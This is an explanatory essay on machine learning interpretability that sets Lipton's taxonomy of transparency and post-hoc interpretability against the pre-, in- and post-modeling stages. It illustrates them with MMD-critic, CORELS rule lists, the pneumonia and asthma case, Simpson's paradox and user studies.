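# Lipton's taxonomy of interpretability and the case that post-hoc explanations can mislead

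## What Lipton's paper says and where the three stages come from

Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a machine learning model or its outputs. Such models now help banks decide on loans and courts decide on bail, and often nobody can follow the calculation behind a particular result. Researchers have proposed many ways to make models interpretable without agreeing on what the word means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that it refers to several distinct properties, which he sorted into two broad groups. Transparency means understanding how a model works. Post-hoc interpretability means drawing information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works, and Lipton warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. Other researchers separately classified methods by the stage of a project at which they apply.

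Zachary Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and revised it in 2017. A longer version with the same title (Lipton, 2018) appeared in *Queue*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, and in *Communications of the ACM*. The versions differ in a few places that matter for anyone citing the taxonomy.

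### Models, training and black boxes

Lipton focuses on supervised models, which calculate a prediction from an input. The input is a list of features, or recorded facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The prediction may be a number, such as the probability that the patient will die of pneumonia, or a label, such as "spam". The model's parameters are numbers that determine how the features combine to produce the prediction. A training algorithm compares the model's predictions with the known answers for many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on a test set of examples they kept out of training.

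Training of this kind picks up correlations, whatever their origin. Lipton gives the example of an image collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on test images from the same collection.

Three kinds of model recur throughout the literature. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

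prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight on that feature, and b is a constant. The weights and the constant are the parameters. If the weight on age is 0.03, one more year of age adds 0.03 to the score as long as the other features stay the same.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. The first question, at the top, might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Each answer, yes or no, leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the prediction.

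A neural network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum, much as a linear model does, then applies a simple non-linear function and sends the result to units in the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. Its features are often raw data such as the pixels of a photograph, and it can have millions or billions of weights. No one has assigned a meaning to any of these weights.

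A black box is a model whose computation is too complex for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. In their survey *Machine Learning Interpretability*, Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) repeat a test for the first kind, which is that a system has become a black box once it is easier to experiment with than to understand. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its closed code made its biased results harder to audit. Publishing the code and weights of a large neural network would end the secrecy, but the network would still be too complex to follow.

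### A word without a definition

Lipton objected that researchers called models interpretable without arguing for the claim, and that few defined the word. Lipton thought that either everyone agreed on a definition no one had written down, or there was no definition and the claims only looked scientific. After reviewing the literature, Lipton settled on the second explanation, because researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons and attributed it to different features of a model.

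The paper is a critical essay. It contains no experiment and no systematic count of how authors used the term, so its conclusion rests on the examples Lipton chose. But others at the time reached much the same view. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017), in their ICML tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, reported "little consensus" on what interpretable machine learning is or how to measure it. The confusion extended beyond engineers. Carvalho and colleagues recount that a House of Lords review of AI in Britain found its expert witnesses using "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably, and chose "intelligibility" instead.

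In the more original part of the essay, Lipton asks why people want interpretability at all. The usual score for a supervised model depends only on its predictions and the right answers. When people ask for an interpretation as well, Lipton infers that they have an objective the score leaves out. The standard example is hiring, where an employer wants a procedure that is productive, ethical and legal, but no one knows how to write ethics or legality as a mathematical function. If someone could, developers would add that function to the training objective and consider the problem solved.

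Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher, gave an audience a concrete example of the same gap. Suppose a hospital has data on a million patients, with thousands of good clinical features, and a state-of-the-art model reaches an AUC of 0.95 on the test set. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Caruana said the model is not safe to use on real patients until a human expert can understand and edit it.

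Lipton describes two kinds of mismatch. Sometimes the goal is hard to quantify, as with ethics in hiring. In other cases the goal is clear, but the test data do not resemble the conditions in which the model will run, because customers' tastes shift or because using the model changes what happens next. Better test data would help with the second problem but do little for the first. Lipton accepts that richer training objectives could remove part of the demand for interpretability. Kim and Doshi-Velez similarly say in their slides that people may no longer need interpretability where they can formalize what they want. They add that nobody needs it where errors have no serious consequences or where the problem is already well studied.

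The 2018 text lists five motives.

- Trust: people want grounds for relying on a model, though Lipton points out that if trust only meant confidence in its accuracy, a good test score would supply it and interpretability would serve no purpose.
- Causality: researchers hope that the associations in a model, such as one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest causal hypotheses that they can then test by experiment.
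- Transferability: users want a model to keep working when conditions differ from those of its training data.
- Informativeness: a model may serve to inform a human decision-maker, for instance by pointing a doctor to similar past cases.
- Fair and ethical decision making: people want to check that predictions, such as those of reoffending, do not discriminate by race, and accuracy gives little assurance of that.

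The original workshop text had only the first four of these; fairness came in with revision.

A pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described shows how transferability can fail despite a good test score. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records, presumably because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that had lowered their risk. A test set drawn from the same records could not have exposed the problem because it would have contained the same pattern.

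### Two kinds of interpretability

After laying out the motives, Lipton divided the properties and techniques that supposedly make a model interpretable into two groups. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?", and post-hoc interpretability concerns the question "what else can the model tell me?"

Transparency comes at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training procedure is algorithmically transparent if people understand its behaviour and can prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution.

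The later versions list four forms of post-hoc interpretability. Text explanations describe a prediction in words and often come from a second model trained to write them. Visualizations are pictures that give clues about what a model has learned. Local explanations describe what the output depends on near one input. Explanations by example show which other cases the model treats as most similar. The workshop text listed three forms and put the heat maps known as saliency maps under visualization. Lipton later gave local explanations their own heading and moved saliency maps there.

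Lipton's best evidence that the two groups are separate is that humans have post-hoc interpretability but none of the three kinds of transparency. People often explain their decisions in words, and other people find the explanations useful. But no one can step through the workings of a brain, or say what each part of it contributes to a choice of job candidate. Anyone who says that human decisions are interpretable but black boxes are not must therefore be using "interpretable" in two senses.

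Lipton asked authors to specify a definition whenever they claim that a model is interpretable. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. For a post-hoc method, they should state an objective and give evidence that the method achieves it. The requirement for post-hoc methods is more demanding, because an explanation may satisfy readers even if no one has checked whether it is correct.

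### Where the three stages come from

Many readers meet the subject through a scheme that differs from Lipton's and sorts methods into those used before, during and after modeling. The two are easily confused because the last stage is also called "post hoc" and writers cite Lipton alongside the scheme. Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2018 version has a pre-modeling category, and both of Lipton's questions are about an existing model. The closest the text comes is a requirement under decomposability that the inputs themselves make sense to a person, and a remark under informativeness that people sometimes train a model when their real aim is to explore the data.

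The division into three stages goes back at least to a 2017 ICML tutorial by Been Kim, then at Google Brain, and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard. They sorted "types of interpretable methods" under three headings: "Before building any model", "Building a new model" and "After building a model". The first covered visualization and exploratory data analysis. The second covered models built from rules or from a separate term for each feature, models that reason from stored cases, and constraints such as sparsity, which leaves most weights at zero. The third covered tests of how changes in the input affect the output, simpler models trained to mimic a black box, and the study of a network's hidden layers (those between input and output). They cautioned on a slide that these were "Not mutually exclusive categories".

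Two years later Carvalho and colleagues gave the stages the short names pre-model, in-model and post-model, crediting a 2018 tutorial by the same pair, and matched them to Lipton's terms. They equated in-model interpretability with "intrinsic" interpretability, which comes from restricting a model's form and which they said is also called transparency. They equated post-model interpretability with post hoc interpretability. Their table of correspondences lists "N.A." for pre-model because they had no matching term. Outside the journals, Towards Data Science's *The How of Explainable AI* (2019) used similar labels that same month, namely "pre-modelling explainability", "explainable modelling" and "post-modelling explainability".

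The two divisions line up roughly as follows.

| Stage | What people do | Nearest category in Lipton | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-modeling | Study the data before a model exists | None | Lipton's categories all presuppose a model |
| In-modeling | Build a model in a form that people can read | Transparency, chiefly simulatability and decomposability | A readable form can still grow too large to follow |
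| Post-modeling | Analyse a model after training | Post-hoc interpretability | Some analyses after training do study the mechanism |

Lipton's categories depend on what a person comes to understand, while the three stages depend on when someone applies the method. Course slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024) introduce the stages with the question "At which step of the ML Pipeline?" The two classifications don't have to match, but they often do, because the usual way to get a model whose mechanism people can follow is to build it that way from the start.

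Classified by stage, decision trees of any size are in-modeling, but by Lipton's standard a small tree is simulatable and a large enough one is not. Kim and Doshi-Velez had their audience follow trees by hand. An early tree had three questions and a later one had more than twenty, after which they asked whether anyone could explain the overall logic. Lipton also wrote that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not "intrinsically interpretable", which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that uses "intrinsic" and "transparent" as synonyms.

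Algorithmic transparency does not fit well into any of the stages either, because it is knowledge about the training procedure, which a person can have without seeing the data or the finished model. Carvalho and colleagues moved it to a separate heading, the "scope" of an explanation, and added that the field is really interested in models, not the algorithms that produce them.

In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez use "transparency" in another sense, to mean openness about data, process and source code, and they list interpretable models as a separate approach. A company could be fully transparent in that sense and still release a model that no one can follow.

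t-SNE draws data with many features as a flat map on which similar items tend to lie close together. Carvalho and colleagues list it as pre-model and Lipton lists it as post-hoc, and both are right for the use they have in mind. An analyst can run t-SNE on raw patient records before training anything, which gives a picture of the data. The analyst can also run it on the numbers that a trained network computes internally for those same patients, which gives a picture of how the network represents them.

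## Pre-modeling: understanding the data before there is a model

Pre-modeling interpretability covers methods that need only the data. For example, a t-SNE map of raw patient records is just as useful if nobody trains a model on the records. A method that also needs a model's weights, predictions or errors belongs to a later stage, even when people use it to learn about the data.

In *Pre-modeling Explainability*, lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino, Pastor divides pre-modeling work into exploring the data, preparing features that people can read, and documenting the dataset.

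### Exploring, preparing and documenting data

Exploration usually starts with summary statistics, such as the mean and spread of each feature, the share of missing values and any outliers. An analyst might then use a projection method, such as t-SNE or principal component analysis (PCA), to reduce many features to a two-dimensional map. PCA replaces the original features with a few weighted combinations of them that keep as much of the variation as possible. Clustering algorithms such as k-means sort similar records into groups. Before training a model, a hospital would want to know if blood pressure readings were missing for most patients over 80, or if one cluster contained only patients from a single clinic.

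Preparing readable features means deciding which ones to keep and how to express them. A developer can replace exact ages with "young", "adult" and "senior", or reduce a long series of measurements to its average over fixed periods. If several features are strongly correlated, the developer can keep just one of them. These steps make the data easier to read but discard information. If the age bands are under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60, a model cannot use age to distinguish a patient of 31 from one of 59.

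Pastor also lists recursive feature elimination, which is not strictly a pre-modeling method because it selects features by training a model. It drops the features that contributed least, then repeats the process with those that remain.

Documentation records what the numbers cannot show. A well-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. It has seven headings:

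- Motivation: why someone created the dataset, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what it contains, including known errors and redundancies.
- Collection process: how people acquired the data, and who took part.
- Preprocessing, cleaning or labelling: what anyone did to the data afterwards.
- Uses: the tasks for which it is or is not suitable.
- Distribution: how others can get it, and under what licence.
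- Maintenance: who will update it and answer questions.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed similar "data statements" for collections of text, and another group designed a "dataset nutrition label".

The pneumonia records show why a hospital might want both exploration and documentation. A simple table would have revealed the lower death rate among patients with asthma, but not why it was lower. A note about their treatment under "collection process", if someone had thought to write one, would have given readers reason to distrust the pattern.

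### MMD-critic: typical cases and the ones they miss

When a dataset is too large to read in full, people can still look at a few well-chosen records. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argued that typical examples are rarely sufficient, because people also need to see what those examples leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes, a small set of data points that together resemble the whole dataset. It then picks criticisms, data points that the prototypes represent badly.

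The method relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−γ(x − y)²), which equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how fast it falls. Given n data points x and m prototypes z, MMD-critic looks for the prototypes that minimize the squared "maximum mean discrepancy":

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

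Each sum runs over all pairs, including a point paired with itself. The first term is the average similarity among the data points, which does not depend on the choice of prototypes. The middle term lowers the total when prototypes lie close to many data points. The last term raises it when prototypes lie close to each other, since near-duplicates add little. If every data point were a prototype, MMD² would be zero.

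To find criticisms, the method calculates a "witness function" at each remaining point:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the data near x, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent it. Points with large values of either sign can become criticisms. An extra term in the selection favours criticisms that differ from one another.

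For example, four patients might stay in hospital for 1, 2, 3 and 10 days. With γ set to 1, stays that differ by one day have a similarity of 0.37, those that differ by two days have 0.02, and those that differ by seven or more days have practically zero.

| Stay in days | MMD² with this stay as the only prototype | Witness value when the prototype is 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.48 | (prototype) |
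| 3 | 0.65 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

The 2-day stay gives the lowest MMD², so it becomes the prototype. The witness value is close to zero at 1 and 3 days and much larger at 10, so the 10-day stay becomes the criticism. Most people would make the same choices from these four numbers.

The result depends on the analyst's choices. MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time and keeps those it already has. If the analyst asks for two, it adds the ten-day stay, which was previously a criticism, and MMD² falls to 0.16. The best candidates for criticism are then the stays of 1 and 3 days. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists the number of examples among the method's limitations, because choosing it requires domain knowledge. Another limitation is the choice of similarity measure. If the hospital had recorded the same stays in hours and γ had stayed at 1, the similarity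 between any two patients would have been practically zero, and all four would have made equally good prototypes.

Large datasets are also difficult, since the method may have to compare every pair of points. In their slides, Kim and colleagues imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what they are like. A billion images form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study with four people. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new image belonged to. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when they saw prototypes and criticisms for each group, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with all the images. They took longer with criticisms, averaging 1.37 minutes per question compared with 1.04 minutes with prototypes alone. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club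 slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, noted the small number of subjects. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points for prototypes alone, so the study gives little support to the claim that criticisms improve on prototypes. The comparison with random images is more encouraging but still preliminary. The task also tested only whether people understood groups of photographs, not whether they understood a model.

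### Raw data and learned representations

However, the method compared the animal photographs using 2,048 numbers per image that a trained neural network had calculated, rather than the raw pixels. Kim and Doshi-Velez later listed MMD-critic under "Before building any model", but by a strict definition this use of it does not qualify, because the researchers used one model to examine the data. Jitkrittum asked how much the network's numbers had affected the outcome, which is a fair question, since another network might have made different images look typical.

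The same difference explains why t-SNE counts as pre-model when applied to raw data and as post-hoc when applied to a network's internal numbers. On a map of the raw data, two patients lie close together if their records are alike. On a map of the internal numbers, they lie close together if the network computes similar numbers for them. This can happen even when their records differ a good deal, which would be a clue about the network.

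According to the *Prototypes* page of the documentation for DEEL's software library, users can change a setting to run a prototype method either on the original inputs, which finds prototypes of the dataset, or on a model's internal representation, which finds prototypes relevant to the model. MMD-critic can also serve as a model. Kim and colleagues used it to classify handwritten digits by giving each new image the label of its most similar prototype, and it did about as well as, or better than, the other prototype methods they tried. The same algorithm can therefore be used at all three stages, depending on its input and how the user applies the result.

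### Readable data and readable models

Understanding the data does not make a model interpretable. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on a table of 20 well-documented features, such as age and blood pressure. With two hidden layers of 100 units each and a single output, the network has 12,301 parameters. A doctor may know exactly what every column means and where it came from, and still have no idea how the network combines them.

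Even a very simple model can also be hard to interpret if its features are unreadable. Suppose a bank uses PCA to reduce 30 facts about each customer to three mixtures, then refuses a loan whenever the second mixture exceeds 1.7. Anyone can apply this rule, but it gives a rejected customer no usable reason, because the second mixture combines income, postcode, age and 27 other facts. Lipton makes the same point in saying that models with "highly engineered or anonymous features" are not decomposable. Kim and Doshi-Velez likewise warned that rule-based models work only if the original features are interpretable. PCA is a standard tool for exploring data, but a model trained on its output can be harder to understand.

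Some researchers nevertheless treat pre-modeling as a kind of interpretability, and their case is reasonable. Many worries about models are really about the data. If a collection of faces contains few people with dark skin, a simple count can show this before anyone trains a model, whereas explanations of individual predictions might never reveal it. And people who want a model only to explore the data may need just a good map of it or a few prototypes.

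The opposing view is that pre-modeling is only a precondition of the other kinds. If the hospital trained the network above and a three-question decision tree on the same table, every pre-modeling method would give the same result for both, because these methods use only the data. They could not show that one model is easier to understand than the other. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes a related problem called the Rashomon effect, in which several models perform about equally well but have different interpretations. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the data could not tell from it which of these models the training algorithm had produced.

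If interpretability means understanding a model or its outputs, the second view is more accurate, though only some pre-modeling work is a precondition. A model needs readable features to be decomposable, but a reader can follow a three-question tree without a datasheet or a cluster plot. Those instead help the reader judge whether the tree's rules are likely to hold for patients outside the dataset.

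### What recent surveys put in the category

Surveys and guides from 2025 and 2026 define pre-modeling differently, and some leave it out. *Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses the narrow definition. A knowledge graph is a network of things and the named relations between them. The survey counts building one from a dataset, or using one to standardize a dataset, as pre-modeling explainability.

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, define the category much more broadly. They include data augmentation, which means adding rotated, flipped or noisy copies of images to the training set. This gives the model more examples to learn from, but it is hard to see how it helps a person understand the data or the model. They also include models that are interpretable by design, such as short lists of rules, which the usual division places at the in-modeling stage.

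TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies, has a category called "data-related explainability". It includes spotting groups missing from a dataset, which needs only the data, and tracing which data points most influenced a model, which can't be done until the model exists. The stage names have also spread beyond interpretability. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "pre-model" for applying privacy protections to the data before training.

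Other works have no data stage. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) divides methods by stage into only ante-hoc and post-hoc, and *Methods Overview* similarly divides them into models interpretable by design and post-hoc methods. Without a data stage, prototypes and criticisms have to be classified elsewhere. Molnar's chapter puts them among the post-hoc methods that describe a model as a whole, and *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) discusses them in its taxonomy for explaining model outputs. Yet both works define prototypes as points that represent a data distribution and criticisms as points that do not, and neither definition involves a model.

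## Transparency: models a person can follow

Of Lipton's three levels of transparency, simulatability applies to the whole model, decomposability to its parts, and algorithmic transparency to the procedure that trained it. A model can have one of these and lack the others.

### Simulatability

A simulatable model is one that a person can work through in reasonable time, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, printed a complete example. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, and it predicts whether an offender will be arrested again within two years:

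1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule, but the second rule fits him, so the model predicts arrest and the remaining rules don't matter. If he were 24 with the same record, none of the first three rules would fit and the model would predict no arrest. A reader can also see which facts the model doesn't use, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS, a commercial tool with similar error rates on the same data, needs more than 130 facts about each person.

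Other models are equally simple in form but too big for a person to follow. A linear model that predicts a disease from the activity of 5,000 genes has the same form as one with five features, but a person would need to do 5,000 multiplications to reproduce one prediction. At ten seconds each, that would take almost 14 hours. A training method called the lasso can help by setting many of the weights to zero, which removes those features from the calculation.

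Lipton did not say how much time is "reasonable", but argued that because human abilities are limited, people's answers would differ by only a few orders of magnitude. On this view, a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree or a very long list of rules.

A model can also be far larger than the computation needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions along every path has 2²⁰ leaves, or just over a million. Nobody could read the whole tree, but any single prediction takes only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction. Which one matters depends on the reader. A patient who wants to check a diagnosis needs only one path, whereas a regulator who wants to know if the tree ever treats men and women differently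 may need to search all of it.

Rudin describes a similar case in lending. A model might contain hundreds of clauses, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", and refuse a loan if any of them is true. A rejected customer needs to see only the clause that applied. An approval takes much longer to check, because someone has to confirm that every clause is false. Rudin's example assumes the lender has to justify only refusals.

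### Decomposability

A linear model is decomposable only if its weights have an intuitive meaning, usually the strength of the association between each feature and the outcome. Lipton warned that this interpretation is fragile even when the features are clear. For instance, the association between vaccination and flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

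The following invented figures show how this can happen.

| Group | Vaccinated people | Flu among the vaccinated | Unvaccinated people | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But most of the vaccinated people are elderly, and elderly people catch flu more often, so the vaccinated have more flu overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The best-fitting linear model, in the sense of least squared error, depends on whether it includes age:

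risk in % = 7.2 + 1.2 × vaccinated

risk in % = 4.8 − 6 × vaccinated + 12 × elderly

Here "vaccinated" and "elderly" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Adding age changes the weight on vaccination from +1.2 to −6. The new weight has the right sign, but it averages a 10-point reduction among the elderly and a 2-point reduction among the young, so it describes neither group. The model with age even predicts a risk of −1.2% for vaccinated young people.

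A feature can also receive a large weight when it has no association with the outcome. Suppose one thermometer reading depends on both a patient's fever and the warmth of the room, and a second thermometer measures only the room. The room's temperature is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. A good linear model will still give the second reading a negative weight, because subtracting the room's temperature makes the first reading a more accurate measure of fever. Someone who read the weight as an association would wrongly conclude that warm rooms protect against illness.

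Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) uses them to argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing the causal structure of its training data, though it accepts that simple models can make some interpretations easier. The argument is convincing if the goal is to learn about illness from the weights. But a reader can still see from the weights exactly how the model combines the two thermometers, and can't see how a large neural network combines its inputs by reading its weights.

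### Additive models and the asthma pattern

Generalized additive models are more flexible than linear models but keep much of their decomposability. They replace each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each f is a function of a single feature, and a linear model is the special case where every f is a straight line. People can read the model as a set of graphs. The graph for age might stay level up to 50 and then rise steeply, which a single weight could not express. Some versions add terms that depend on two features at once, which developers can draw as heat maps.

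Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained a model of this kind to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and 46 features for each patient. The model had one graph per feature and ten heat maps. It reached an AUC of 0.857 on the test set, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees.

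This model gave asthma patients a lower risk of death. Researchers had first found the pattern twenty years earlier, while comparing several kinds of model on the same problem. A neural network was the most accurate, but another system produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that the team took this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Asthma patients received more aggressive treatment and had probably also sought help sooner, since they tend to notice trouble with their breathing.

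The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. They decided against the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low risk for a similar reason. They chose logistic regression instead, a linear model that converts its score into a probability. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight on asthma.

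The additive model later showed that the concern was justified. Its graphs showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the old rules had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these two groups, like the patients with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The team found no recorded values in that range, because the database used 0 for normal and unmeasured heart rates. A simple plot of the data before training would also have shown this gap.

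To repair the model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana advised against removing asthma from the training data, because other features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, could then absorb part of the pattern and make it harder to notice. He also pointed out that whether the pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would want to keep it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit would not.

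The case is good evidence that decomposability can expose a dangerous pattern that a test score does not reveal. However, the graphs showed only that the model lowered its risk estimate for asthma patients, and doctors had to suggest why. This pattern was unusually easy to catch, since even people with no medical training would find it strange. A subtler one might have gone unnoticed among 56 graphs and heat maps.

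### Algorithmic transparency

Lipton thought a proof that training will reach a unique solution might give some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself on unseen data.

Linear models are the standard example of algorithmic transparency. Suppose a model predicts y by multiplying x by a single weight w, and the training data are two points, one with x = 1 and y = 2 and the other with x = 2 and y = 3. The total squared error is

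(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13

On a graph this is a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at w = 1.6. It is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points never passes below the curve. A procedure that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps will approach 1.6 from any starting point. With more features the curve becomes a bowl in more dimensions, but the same reasoning applies.

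Now suppose the model has two layers with one weight each, so that its prediction is w₁ × w₂ × x. The error is lowest whenever the two weights multiply to 1.6, so there is no unique solution. The weights could be 1 and 1.6, 2 and 0.8, or −1 and −1.6. If both weights start at 0, the error surface is level there and the procedure never moves, even though the error is 13. This model is far simpler than a real deep network, which has non-linear functions between its layers and many more weights.

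Lipton wrote in 2016 that people did not understand how the training of deep networks worked and could not guarantee beforehand that it would succeed on a new problem. Theorists have since proved that, under certain conditions, training can fit the data almost perfectly if the network is wide enough. Developers can also often predict a large network's average error from smaller training runs. But people generally can't use these results to predict which of the many possible solutions a particular run will reach. In *ML interpretability*, a 2024 philosophical study of simple models, Räz still called it an open puzzle that deep networks predict so well despite their many parameters and complicated interactions.

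Linear models do not always have a unique solution either. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, a model can divide the contribution of height between the two columns in infinitely many ways without changing any prediction. Rudin notes that strongly correlated features can also lead to very different linear models that perform equally well.

Decision trees show that a model can be simulatable even if its training procedure offers few guarantees. Standard methods choose one question at a time and do not look for the best tree overall. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. CORELS avoids the first of these problems by searching for the rule list that minimizes

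share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them. On the Florida data it found a provably optimal list in under a minute.

### Linear models and deep networks

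Many people prefer linear models to deep networks because they consider linear models more interpretable. Lipton argued that whether linear models are more interpretable depends on what one means by interpretability.

Lipton accepted that linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks. Which is more simulatable depends on size, since a person could work through a network with a dozen weights much faster than a linear model that uses 5,000 genes as inputs.

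Lipton's definition of decomposability requires a model's inputs, parameters and calculations all to have intuitive meanings. Lipton observed that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed features, which people can understand. To match their accuracy, linear models often need features that engineers have transformed so heavily that the weights no longer mean much, as Lipton and colleagues had found in earlier work on hospital records. But this argument covers only the inputs. The parameters and calculations of a deep network generally have no intuitive meanings, so deep networks are generally not decomposable either, although researchers who study circuits inside networks are trying to find such meanings.

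Lipton also thought deep networks had an advantage for some kinds of post-hoc interpretation, because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualize or group. Linear models had a better record in studying the natural world, but Lipton knew of no theoretical reason this had to be so.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives another reason to doubt that linear models are always easier to interpret. In one experiment, the outcome depended only on age and body mass index. As the researchers made this relationship less linear, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features. They preferred boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, even where both models were equally accurate. This supports Lipton if "interpretable" means that a model reveals the true pattern in the data. But boosted trees are still not simulatable, since a person would have to work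 through every tree to reproduce a prediction.

### Experiments with people

The definitions of transparency refer to what a person can do, so researchers can test them on people. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 adults online and asked them to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer based on two to five features, which were meaningless so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge. For the logistic regression and the network, participants followed the arithmetic on a worksheet. They then had to give the model's answer after a small change to one feature, without a new worksheet for repeating the calculation.

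The researchers analysed the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did best with trees. The difference between logistic regression and the network on the original input was not statistically significant, possibly because the two worksheets were so similar. After the change, participants did no better than chance with the network, which suggests that many of those who had completed its worksheet correctly had not learned how it behaved.

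Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each prediction required. Participants took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for decision trees, but not for the other two models. The tasks were artificial, but a defence lawyer might similarly want to check how a client's risk score was calculated and find out what would have changed it. Almost a quarter of participants got the original tree prediction wrong, so even small trees are not simulatable for everyone.

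In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether transparency helps people make better decisions. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came mainly from how the researchers presented the models.

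Participants who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box did. Following the predictions more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

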